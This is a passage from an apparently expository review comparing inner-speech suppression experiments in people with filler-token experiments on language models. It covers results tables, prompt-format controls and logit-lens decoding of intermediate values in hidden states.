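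Neither of these failures involved Russian speakers, but both make it riskier to rely on a single experiment with 21 people per group. However, in their 2025 review, *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Linguistic Influence on Perception*, Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken consider it reliably shown that language can modify perception, though researchers still disagree about how.

### Finding the right corner

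The best-known claim that people need language to combine different kinds of information comes from a 1999 study by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson. Adults stood in a small rectangular room with one blue wall and watched someone hide an object in a corner. They closed their eyes, turned until they were disoriented, and then looked for the object.

The shape of the room narrows the search to two corners. If the object was in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner fits the same description. People have to use the blue wall to choose between them, and they normally did so without difficulty. When they had to shadow speech, they went to the two corners about equally often. When they clapped along to a rhythm instead, they could still use the blue wall.

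Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people need language to combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall, in a thought such as "left of the blue wall". If they are right, inner speech makes a new kind of thought possible, which is a much more basic role than helping people remember a carried digit.

In 2008, Ratliff and Newcombe reported three experiments that undermined this conclusion. They reproduced the original result when participants did not know what they would have to do, but not when participants received explicit instructions. A spatial second task disrupted the use of the coloured wall at least as much as shadowing did. In a larger room, neither task prevented participants from using the wall.

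Better instructions or a bigger room helped people who were shadowing, which suggests that language is not the only way to combine shape and colour. More likely, people paid little attention to the wall when they were busy and had no reason to think it mattered. Clapping may also have been too easy a control. Frank and colleagues note that a clapped rhythm carries far less information than speech, and found that people with musical training copied rhythms much more easily than others.

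The review's count of 2 out of 12 for this kind of task fits the later experiments better than the original experiment. People may well say "left of the blue wall" to themselves, and doing so may sometimes help, but they can find the corner without it.

### When blocking words helps

Repeating a syllable sometimes improves performance. Brandimonte, Hitch and Bishop showed this in 1992 by asking people to memorise pictures and then change them in their minds. For instance, someone who had memorised a drawing of a wrapped sweet might have to remove one of the twisted ends and recognise that the remaining shape looks like a fish.

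People were better at mentally removing part of a remembered picture and identifying what was left if they had repeated a syllable while memorising the pictures, but only when the pictures were easy to name. With pictures that were hard to name, repeating a syllable made no difference. The likely reason is that people who see a sweet silently say "sweet" and then remember the word at the expense of the exact shape. The word is enough to recall what the drawing was of, but they need the shape to see that removing one end of the sweet leaves a fish. Repeating a syllable prevented people from naming the picture, so they relied on the image.

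The comparison with hard-to-name pictures matters because speaking can also speed people up for reasons unrelated to words. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* cites earlier studies in which people responded faster while repeating a syllable or hearing a regular beat. But such a general boost should have helped with all the pictures.

So inner speech can hurt performance on some tasks, which the introductory argument did not allow for. People may use it anyway out of habit. An experiment could also find no overall effect because words helped with some items and hurt with others. If Brandimonte and colleagues had mixed their pictures with a list of words to remember, the two effects might have cancelled out.

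### What a null result leaves open

When suppression has no selective effect, the simplest explanation is that people did not need inner speech for the task. Several other explanations are possible, and they matter most for the tasks at the bottom of the review's table.

Blocking inner speech in adults tests only whether they still use words for a skill, and language may have shaped that skill earlier. Nedergaard and colleagues make this point about theory of mind. Language seems to be important for it in childhood, but only one of the four papers, which mostly used false-belief tasks, found a selective effect in adults. A child might learn to think about beliefs by hearing sentences like "she thinks it's in the box", and later do so without words.

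A computer model illustrates how this could happen with colour. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compared English and Russian versions of a neural network designed to resemble the brain. The Russian version represented shades of blue more differently from one another than the English version did, with average dissimilarity scores of 11.93 and 7.92. For shades of green, which both languages cover with one word, the scores were almost identical. If people's brains changed in the same way, repeating "the" would not undo the change. But Winawer and colleagues' results suggest that such changes are not the whole explanation in people.

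Words may also come to mind too automatically for a second task to block them. *Language and Color Perception* describes a study of Greek speakers, who also have separate words for light and dark blue. Changes between the two shades produced a larger visual mismatch response in their brains than in English speakers' brains. This response can occur even when people aren't paying attention to the colours, so it probably doesn't depend on silently saying their names. Similarly, when the digits made Russian speakers slower across the boundary than within it, Winawer and colleagues suggested that people might have kept trying to use the names even though the names no longer helped.

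Naming and performance can also be linked when people aren't using words during the task. In *Categorical Biases in Perceiving Spatial Relations*, how well people told positions apart varied with how easy the positions were to name. The researchers predicted that verbal interference would weaken this link if words were responsible for it, but Nedergaard and colleagues report that it didn't. Perhaps the names had already shaped how people see positions, or perhaps languages tend to have names for positions that people already find easy to tell apart. Interference can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither requires people to use the names during the task.

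The control task can also hide an effect. Suppose people find the right corner 95% of the time when undisturbed, 70% of the time while shadowing and 70% while doing a spatial task. The selective effect is zero, even though shadowing lowered their accuracy by 25 points. Both tasks might have distracted them equally, or the spatial task might have interfered with their sense of the room while shadowing interfered with their use of words. This is a particular problem in navigation research, where the usual non-verbal control uses the same abilities the main task needs. If accuracy stays at 95% in all three conditions, the case that the task doesn't need inner speech is much stronger.

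Finally, an experiment may be too small or too imprecise to detect a modest effect. If the estimated selective effect is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 6, the true effect could still be 5 points. Researchers can make a null result more convincing by giving the same people a second main task that suppression is known to disrupt, such as remembering a printed list of words. If suppression impairs their memory for the list but not their performance on the first task, it is harder to argue that the suppression was too weak or the group too small.

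## How a filler-token experiment works and what it has shown

The first filler-token experiments on language models, in 2022 and 2023, found that adding dots did not improve accuracy. In recent experiments, some models gained nothing from filler, while others nearly doubled their scores. The researchers all followed roughly the same procedure but differed in details that can change the result.

### The procedure

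In one test, Brauer and colleagues asked models for the atomic number of silicon plus 62. The model has to recall that silicon's atomic number is 14 and then add 62 to get 76. The experiment has five steps.

1. Choose the filler. Brauer's team used dots, the numbers from 1 upwards, or the letters of the alphabet.
2. Set its length. For this question they used ten dots, and in other runs several hundred.
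3. Put the filler between the question and the answer.
4. Show the model worked examples with the same filler. Here there were five. One asked for the age at which the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard died plus 96, followed by ten dots and the correct answer, 138.
5. Force a bare answer. The instructions tell the model to write only the number, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

For the immediate-answer condition, the researchers remove the filler from the question and the worked examples and change nothing else. To measure how far filler falls short of written reasoning, they also have to test the model with written reasoning, which many recent studies don't do.

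A string of numbers uses more filler tokens than the same count of dots. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, counting from 1 to 100 took about 200 tokens.

The filler has to follow the question, because the model processes any filler before it without knowing what the question is. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. When the model multiplied two four-digit numbers, its accuracy was 71.8% with an immediate answer, 80.7% with filler after the question and 73.4% with filler before it. On nested arithmetic expressions, the scores were 45.8%, 52.5% and 44.2%, in the same order. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question.

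Filler in the wrong place is therefore a useful control, a little like foot tapping in the human experiments. It adds the same odd text to the prompt but gives the model no room to work on the problem. If filler helped only by making the prompt longer or stranger, it should have helped in both places.

Researchers usually insert the filler themselves, but they can also have the model write it. This made little difference for Opus 4.5, which scored 82.0% on the multiplications when it wrote the "pauses" itself. Some prompts tell the model that the filler gives it extra space to process the problem. When Baherwani and colleagues removed this hint, accuracy on the multiplications hardly changed, going from 80.7% to 80.8%.

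The last step is the hardest to enforce because some models write out their reasoning even when the instructions forbid it. Researchers must discard those answers, which can distort the score. Where the developer allows it, researchers prevent this by writing the start of the model's reply, "Answer:", so that the model can only continue with the answer. Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, normally reasons at length before replying. Brauer's team made it skip this by inserting an empty reasoning section.

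### How far filler falls short of written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more problems if the worked examples in the prompt include written steps. To test whether the steps helped only because the model produced more tokens before answering, the researchers had models write a row of dots instead of the steps.

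The table shows some of the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five orderings of the worked examples.

| Task | Immediate answer | Dots | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Easier word problems (MAWPS) | 43.2 | 41.3 | 57.9 |
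| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 61.6 | 85.8 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 7.2 | 77.5 |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 49.0 | 50.7 | 99.6 |

Every score was about the same with dots as with an immediate answer. Written reasoning raised all the scores, and on the last-letter task it raised accuracy by 70 points more than dots did.

However, the rows of dots were shorter than the written reasoning. On the maths problems, Wei and colleagues set the number of dots equal to the number of characters in the equation that solves the problem. In one problem, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The equation 5 + 2 * 3 = 11 has 14 characters, whereas the written solution in the worked example has nearly 90. The dots therefore gave LaMDA much less room to compute than its own reasoning did, and the comparison cannot show how an equally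 long row of dots would have affected its answers.

Another condition helps separate the effect of the reasoning steps from that of the sentences expressing them. LaMDA wrote only an equation before its answer. On the easier word problems, it scored 50.1%, about halfway between answering immediately and reasoning in full. On GSM8K, whose problems are hard to turn into a single equation, writing equations did not help (5.4%). In one GSM8K problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it multiplied 25% by the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points. When it reasoned in sentences, it worked out the second score first and got the total right.

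A year later, Lanham and colleagues ran an experiment that fixed the problem of length. Their model had 175 billion parameters and answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests. For each question, they collected 100 samples of written reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, starting at zero tokens and adding five at a time until the row was as long as the longest sample. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tests, and on two of them, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, it fell slightly as the row got longer.

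Most of these eight apparent null results are weak evidence, because reasoning itself had little effect on seven of the tests, ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The dots had a large benefit to reproduce only on the algebra problems, where reasoning added 15 points.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* contains the largest recent comparison of this kind. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%, while 12,000 tokens for written reasoning raised it to 90.6%. Filler therefore supplied about an eighth of the gain from reasoning (5.8 of 45.4 points), and the other 39.6 points required something the filler lacked.

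Longer filler would not have closed the gap, since counting to 1,000 gave 51.5% and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. The 39.6-point difference cannot all be credited to the content of the reasoning, because writing steps down also lets a model carry out a longer chain of them, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. Filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, but Pfau and colleagues had to train models specially to get this result.

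### Filler compared with an immediate answer

Recent models can do better with filler than without it, even when they do far worse than they would with written reasoning. Greenblatt tested this on 17 models with computer-generated arithmetic. Each problem combined six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter problem of the same type would be ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % stands for the remainder after division. Since 15 divided by 7 leaves 1, the answer is (4 − 1) × 2 = 6. The model had to answer either immediately or after filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 100.

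Six of the models solved at least 28% of the problems when answering immediately. Five of these, all from Anthropic or Google, gained between 6 and 14 percentage points from the filler. Opus 4.5, for example, went from 46.8% to 58.7%. None of the eleven models that started at 25% or lower changed by more than chance could explain. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

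The sixth strong model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got much worse, falling from 53.2% to 31.8%. It improved when Greenblatt repeated the question instead of counting, so it can benefit from extra text before its answer. The numbers must have disrupted it somehow, at least on this task.

Opus 4.5 got most of the gain from a little filler. It scored 56.5% with a count to 30, 2 points below its best score, and 55.5% with a count to 1,000, so very long filler worked slightly worse than moderate filler. This rise and fall makes it less likely that the gain was a fluke of one prompt.

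Greenblatt's first study left open whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic. His *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested questions in which a model must recall one fact to find the next. For example, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died? The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. According to Brauer and colleagues, it scored only 18% on the three-step questions without filler. Counting therefore nearly doubled its accuracy on three-step questions, although it had disrupted the same model's arithmetic.

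Brauer's team tested two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks. The first task used only facts that the model had given correctly at least three times out of four when asked for them alone, so its failures there were mostly failures to combine facts it knew. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model answered immediately and when it was given filler.

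| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a given number to a fact | 54 → 72 | – |
| Adding two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Finding a letter in a name the model has to look up | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solving a system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

In the last task, the prompt gives values to a few nonsense names and defines others in terms of them. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29, the model has to double 50 and subtract 21 to get 79, then double that and subtract 29 to get 129. The prompt also includes names irrelevant to the question. The original version was so hard for Kimi K2 that Brauer's team gave it easier numbers, so the two models' scores on this row are not comparable.

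The team tried several lengths of filler, and the scores in the table probably overstate its benefit slightly because they come from lengths that worked well. This selection cannot explain the result on the equations, where every length produced a clear gain, but it matters more for DeepSeek V3's 3-point gain on adding two facts.

With counting as filler, DeepSeek V3 corrected 135 of the 1,500 answers, or 9%. The net gain was only about 3 points, so the model must have gone from right to wrong on roughly another 6%. Filler therefore changed many more answers on this task than the difference between the two averages suggests, because most of the changes cancelled out.

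Training a model to reason in words does not seem to remove the benefit of filler tokens. With Kimi K2.5's written reasoning switched off, filler raised its score from 39% to 48% on adding two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When the model wrote the filler itself, 25 dots raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8%.

Baherwani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, giving 13 models the nested arithmetic and the four-digit multiplications, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. For three of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5), they could not write the start of the reply, so they could not fully prevent written reasoning. Opus 4.6 showed by far the largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic, but this lack of control makes its score hard to trust. The table covers the ten models whose answer format they could enforce.

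| Model | Arithmetic: immediate answer → filler | Multiplication: immediate answer → filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
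| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Each score is based on about 1,000 problems. Both conditions used the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise, but changes of a point or two are still weak evidence of a real effect. If the conditions had used different problems, a difference of about 4 points could easily arise by chance at accuracies near 50%.

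On arithmetic, filler clearly helped only three of the ten models. The results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are close to Greenblatt's, as expected, because Baherwani's team built their problems to his design. On multiplication, filler helped more models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which it had not helped on arithmetic, so whether a model benefits from filler evidently depends partly on the task.

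Filler did not help Qwen3-235B on either task, but it did on a third, in which models read a short piece of computer code and count the variables that receive a value. All 17 kinds of filler the team tried raised the model's accuracy on this task. Most of the other models already did so well on it that filler could not improve their accuracy.

### Where filler made almost no difference

Filler tokens have almost no effect on how some current models score on ordinary benchmarks. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics) and ARC (1,172 questions on school science). They tried six kinds of filler, including spaces, line breaks and full stops, in amounts from 16 to more than 8,000.

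The table gives the percentages correct with spaces as filler. For each model, the filler score is the best of several lengths.

| Model | MMLU: none → best filler | ARC: none → best filler |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 82.5 → 82.7 | 95.2 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 78.7 → 78.7 | 92.2 → 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.0 → 67.5 | 78.6 → 81.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.0 → 57.8 | 74.9 → 75.2 |
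| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 40.6 → 44.5 | 42.7 → 53.0 |

The two largest models' scores barely changed, even though picking the best filler length biases the comparison in filler's favour. Their MMLU results are especially informative because the test has 14,000 questions, enough to make a 2-point gain easy to detect. Too much filler lowered scores sharply. With 2,048 spaces, the largest model's MMLU score fell from 82.5% to 45.9%.

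Jang and colleagues emphasise the smaller models, especially SmolLM2, which gained up to 12 points with its best filler. They suggest that extra positions make up for a small model's lack of capacity. Gemma, the second smallest, doesn't fit this explanation well, since spaces lowered its MMLU score at every length.

The pattern is also the reverse of Greenblatt's, in which the weakest models gained nothing. Filler may have helped SmolLM2 for a reason unrelated to working on the question. For instance, a small model that has seen no examples of the format may favour one answer letter, and extra text before the answer could weaken this bias. Jang's team examined Gemma's attention and found that the filler positions attended to the question and the answer options. This shows that Gemma could have used the filler positions to work on the problem, but not that such use caused SmolLM2's gain.

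### What could explain the conflict

Studies comparing filler tokens with an immediate answer have produced conflicting results. They differ in the task, the position of the filler, the worked examples and the skill of the models, and no study has varied all four.

Of the possible explanations for the early null results, placement is the easiest to rule out, because those experiments put the filler in the right place, after the question and before the answer. Misplaced filler can eliminate a gain, as the tests with filler before the question show. Jang's team also found that accuracy on maths problems dropped sharply when the filler followed the word "Answer:", probably because a model that has just read a long row of spaces tends to produce another space.

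The choice of task explains more. Many questions in MMLU and ARC ask for knowledge, and extra processing can't supply a fact the model never learned. Even written reasoning helped little on these tests in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, adding 3.8 points on MMLU, 2.3 on the harder ARC questions and 0.8 on the easier ones. That was a different model, but if reasoning adds so little, a filler gain near zero is unsurprising. Filler has helped most on tasks that require several operations on facts or numbers the model already has.

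Even so, the number of operations can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 gained nothing on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic, yet its accuracy nearly doubled on the systems of equations. Both tasks involve a series of calculations with numbers in the prompt, but the equations need only doubling, tripling, adding and subtracting, while the nested problems can require multiplying two-digit numbers and dividing the result. DeepSeek V3 may have been able to do each step of the equations and had trouble only with combining them.

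On this view, filler helps when a model can solve the parts of a problem but not the whole. That fits the results for the equations and the nested arithmetic better than those for adding two atomic numbers. The addition task should be an ideal case, but DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points on it. When the model gave a wrong answer, Brauer and colleagues could often decode both atomic numbers from its hidden states, but hardly ever the sum, so filler seldom helped it add numbers it already had.

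The effect of filler also depends on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on the multiplications with all 17 kinds of filler. At one filler length and with no examples, filler lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, and 13 of the 17 kinds lowered it. With ten examples, all 17 kinds raised accuracy, by an average of 2.1 points. The examples presumably show the model that the filler is part of the format and that a short answer should follow.

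More examples are not always better, though. At that length, the average gain was 3.0 points with two examples but 1.4 with twenty. A hundred filler tokens helped slightly even without examples.

Lanham's and Jang's teams used no worked examples, which may have hidden a benefit in their larger models. The lack of examples can't explain why LaMDA gained nothing in the study by Wei and colleagues, because their worked examples included dots and had taught it the format. LaMDA was weaker than the models in the recent studies, however, so its low baseline skill is a possible explanation.

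In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, filler helped none of the models that scored 25% or lower without it, and all but one of those that scored 28% or higher. The ten models in Baherwani's table mostly fit the same pattern. Filler did not help any model that solved less than a quarter of the nested problems without it, but three of the four that solved more gained at least 8 points. The fourth, DeepSeek V3.2, started at 34.5% and did not improve.

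The rule does not carry over to other tasks. Kimi K2 rose from 18% to 36% on the systems of equations, while LaMDA solved more than 40% of the easier word problems and gained nothing. Scores depend on how hard the researcher makes the problems, so 25% has no special meaning. A model can also be too good at a task to show a gain. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, already scored 99.3% on multiplication.

The effect of skill is also hard to separate from the effect of the developer. On nested arithmetic, every model that gained in either study came from Anthropic or Google. Those companies' models also tended to be the best at answering immediately, so the results can't show whether they gained because they were more skilled or because of how the companies trained them. Model size might matter too, but neither company publishes it.

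A better way to study skill is to follow one model through its training, which keeps the developer, size and task constant. Jang and colleagues did this with OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developer has released copies saved at many points in training. They tested each copy on ARC with 64 line breaks as filler. The filler lowered accuracy for most of the first phase of training, in which the model learns from general text, but this effect disappeared towards the end of the phase. While the model was learning to follow instructions, filler raised its accuracy by about 1 point at each of the 14 stages they tested.

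One point on ARC is only about 12 questions, and the 14 copies are too alike to count as 14 separate tests. The change from harm to a slight benefit is more interesting than the size of that benefit. It suggests that a model first has to learn not to be disrupted by filler. If so, an early null result could mean either that the extra positions were useless or that they helped a little and the strange text did about as much harm.

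## Are the words really kept out?

Premise 1, that the replacement keeps the words out, can fail because people or models don't follow the instructions. Even if they follow them perfectly, it can fail if the content of the words persists in a form the instructions don't affect.

### Skipped syllables and unwanted reasoning

Suppose someone is adding 48 + 37 + 26 while saying "the" once a second. Silently saying "eighty-five" takes less than a second, so they could do it by skipping one "the". If they did this only on the hard problems, they could keep a good average rate over the whole session and still use inner speech when they needed it.

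Many experiments could not detect such pauses. In the studies that De Livio and colleagues reviewed, some researchers let people choose their own pace, others set a rate, and few used a metronome. People who choose their own pace have no target rate to fall short of. Researchers could record the speech and compare the syllable rate on easy and hard problems. If the rates matched, pauses would be unlikely to explain a null result.

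Language models violate the instructions more visibly. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write counting filler and then give only the answer to an arithmetic problem. It wrote out reasoning anyway in 61.1% of outputs, and Opus 4.6 did in 90.4%.

The researchers discarded these outputs, but models are more likely to write out reasoning when a problem is hard, so the remaining problems are easier than average. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on the answers that remained. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer for it, it wrote out reasoning in only 0.3% of outputs, and its score fell to 57.0%.

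A made-up example shows how discarding outputs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 easy problems and 34% of 500 hard ones right without written reasoning, or 57% overall. It writes out reasoning on 45% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones, and the researcher discards those outputs. The model scores 68% on the remaining 275 easy and 100 hard problems, even though it is no better at arithmetic.

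Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% when it answered immediately. Filler tokens raised its score by 11 points with the answer format enforced, but the gain would have looked like 22 points without enforcement. The researchers couldn't enforce the format for Opus 4.6. Discarding the outputs in which it reasoned left fewer than one in ten, with an accuracy of 90.7%. In another set-up, it reasoned in 68.2% of outputs and scored 80.8% on the rest. Its score was lower when more of its answers counted, as one would expect if the discarded problems were the hard ones.

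The same problem could affect experiments in which a model writes its own filler. Kimi K2.5 produced the filler correctly in 71% of attempts, and Brauer and colleagues calculated its scores from only those attempts. This selection probably doesn't explain most of the model's gain on the systems of equations, though, because it gained about as much when the researchers supplied the filler.

Writing the start of the answer largely solves the problem for models, but researchers have no equivalent way to make a person keep talking.

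### Recognising rhymes while saying "racket"

Even people who repeat a syllable without pausing may still be able to produce the sounds of other words in their heads. In earlier studies, people repeated a syllable while judging whether two written words rhymed or sounded identical. The repetition raised their error rates by less than 10 percentage points. They could make these judgments even for nonsense words, whose sounds they had to work out from the spelling.

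This is puzzling, because suppression normally removes the phonological similarity effect for printed lists, apparently by stopping people from turning print into sound. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017), in *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, proposed that suppression only makes this conversion difficult, so people skip it when they don't need it, as in a memory test, but still do it when they have to judge rhymes.

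They tested this by combining the two tasks. Thirty-six people saw lists of six words, one word every 750 milliseconds, and then had to write each list down in order. In one part of the experiment, they also had to press a button whenever a word rhymed with another in the list. Half of them repeated "racket" continuously while the words appeared, and an experimenter sat in the room to check that they did.

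Some rhyming pairs were spelled differently, such as "yacht" and "clot", so people could not recognise them by sight. Other pairs, such as "give" and "five", looked as if they should rhyme but didn't, so anyone who judged by spelling would get them wrong.

| Adjacent pair | Pressed the button without suppression | Pressed the button with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme with different spelling (yacht, clot) | 92% | 55% |
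| Same spelling but no rhyme (give, five) | 30% | 64% |

Suppression made people much worse at recognising rhymes, and they relied much more on spelling. But they still recognised over half of the rhymes they could not have found by spelling. They were also more likely to press the button for words with matching spellings when the words rhymed. Guessing can't account for much of this, because in a similar task with words that sound identical, people pressed the button on only 2.7% of lists with no similar pair.

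An experimenter listening in the room might have missed very short pauses, and participants could have used inner speech for some of the rhymes during them. But the results agree with the earlier rhyme studies, and the simplest explanation is that suppression weakens the sounds of words without eliminating them. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* cites a similar warning from Saito that repeating a syllable impedes verbal processing but can't be assumed to stop it.

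Suppression interfered less with recognising words that sound identical, such as "beech" and "beach", than with finding rhymes. To find a rhyme, people have to separate the end of a word from its beginning, but they can compare identical-sounding words as wholes. *Language and Short-Term Memory* also argues that suppression mainly disrupts how people handle words in segments, rather than how they process speech sounds in general. If so, someone repeating "the" could still have a fairly intact sound image of "eighty-five".

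These findings weaken the evidence from the similarity effect. When the effect disappears, people may have stopped turning the words into sound because doing so had become too much effort. *The phonological store of working memory*, a critique of Baddeley and Hitch's model, points out that researchers attributed the effect to articulation before they proposed a separate store for sounds. On that account, the effect's disappearance shows that people have stopped articulating the words, but they may still have another way to represent the sounds.

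### How much inner speech remains

Recognising a rhyme is very different from thinking in sentences. In *The brain's conversation with itself*, Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues (2015) asked twenty people directly about their inner speech during suppression. The participants lay in a mock brain scanner and imagined scenes such as being interviewed for a job or leaving a voicemail for a relative, then rated how much inner speech and visual imagery they had experienced, from 0 to 100%. Afterwards, they imagined similar scenes while saying days of the week aloud.

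| Average rating | Normal conditions | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | 72% | 32% |
| Vividness of one's own voice | 72% | 33% |
| Visual imagery | 42% | 45% |

The rating for inner speech fell by more than half but stayed well above zero. Visual imagery hardly changed, so repeating the days did not simply make everything harder to imagine.

The scale doesn't measure how often people talked to themselves, so we can't conclude that they kept 32% of their inner speech. Everyone did the suppression condition second, for half as long, and probably guessed its intended effect. These people were trying to produce inner speech, whereas someone doing arithmetic may abandon it when it becomes difficult. Still, the ratings give little support to the assumption that suppression stops inner speech completely.

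How inner speech could survive depends on what it consists of. On the motor simulation view, as De Livio and colleagues describe it, inner speech simulates speaking, so saying "eighty-five" silently uses much of the same machinery as saying it aloud. A person who is busy saying "the" should therefore find it very hard to say "eighty-five" silently. On the abstraction view, inner speech involves only the early stages of producing speech, before articulation, so a person could select the words "eighty-five" while their mouth was saying something else.

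Recordings from the speech muscles should help decide between these views, but the results have been inconsistent. Studies of speaking aloud show that a word's meaning and grammar become available slightly before its sound, so it is possible that inner speech stops early. Research on reading also suggests that people can process words without articulating them. According to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, Baddeley and colleagues concluded that readers need articulation to keep words in order when memory is under strain, but not to understand individual words or short sentences.

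Both views may be right about different cases. De Livio and colleagues describe a compromise in which inner speech ranges from full simulated speech to something abstract. Suppression would then work best against expanded inner speech and least well against the condensed kind, which Fernyhough considers people's default.

People may also keep the content in a form other than speech. *Phonological similarity effect in complex span task* tested the hypothesis that working memory has two systems for verbal material, one that preserves the sounds of words by rehearsing them and another that uses attention to preserve representations combining several kinds of information. Repeating an easy syllable blocks rehearsal but takes little attention, so someone could lose the sound of "eighty-five" and still remember the number.

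### Reading numbers out of the dots

In a filler-token experiment with an enforced format, the words are absent from the text, but intermediate results may persist in the model's hidden states at the filler tokens.

Brauer and colleagues decoded these states with a technique called the logit lens. At the end of a forward pass, the model converts its last hidden state into a score for each of the roughly 129,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers. If the token "77" scores highly at a dot, the hidden state there probably carries information about 77.

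The researchers decoded each question in five steps.

1. They ran the model and saved the hidden states at every dot. Each state consists of about 7,000 numbers, and there is one for each of the model's roughly 60 layers.
2. They applied the lens to the upper half of the layers, where it is more reliable.
3. They subtracted each token's average score across all the questions, because some tokens, such as formatting marks, score highly whatever the question is.
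4. They added up the remaining scores over all the dots and layers, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
5. They gave this list to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked what number or thing the first model had been thinking about. Sonnet did not see the question or the answer.

One list included "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np", "uranium" and the Chinese word for boron. The question was evidently about boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93.

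The table shows how often the method found the right values on questions that the model had answered correctly. The third column, which doesn't rely on Sonnet, gives the percentage of questions for which all the values were among the two highest-scoring numbers (or the two highest-scoring words, for names).

| Value to find | Model | In the top two | With Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact in "fact plus a given number" | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
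| Both atomic numbers in a sum | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Both atomic numbers in a sum | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| The city or element whose name contains the letter | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| The city or element whose name contains the letter | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| The middle value in a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

To check whether Sonnet was guessing plausible numbers, the researchers gave it lists from the wrong questions, and it found the right values only about 1% of the time. In another test, they left the element names in DeepSeek V3's lists but replaced both atomic numbers with random ones, and Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82% to 39%. Sonnet could presumably still work out some of the numbers from the names, such as 93 from "Np", so the scores without Sonnet are safer evidence that the numbers themselves were present.

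The positions of the numbers also make sense. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first appeared most clearly in the early dots and the second in later ones. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

### Moving the hidden states

Finding 77 in a hidden state doesn't show that the model used it, because the number might be a by-product of reading the question. To test whether it did, Brauer and colleagues took the information stored at the dots for one question and put it into another.

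Suppose the question is again silicon's atomic number plus 62, so the correct answer is 76. A second question, the donor, asks for Kierkegaard's age at death plus 62. He died at 42, so the answer is 104. Both questions have the same number of dots.

1. Run the model on the Kierkegaard question and save what each layer stores at the dots for later positions to read.
2. Run it on the silicon question, but replace the information stored at its dots with the saved information. Leave the question itself unchanged.
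3. Check how highly the model now ranks 104 among all the tokens it could write next.

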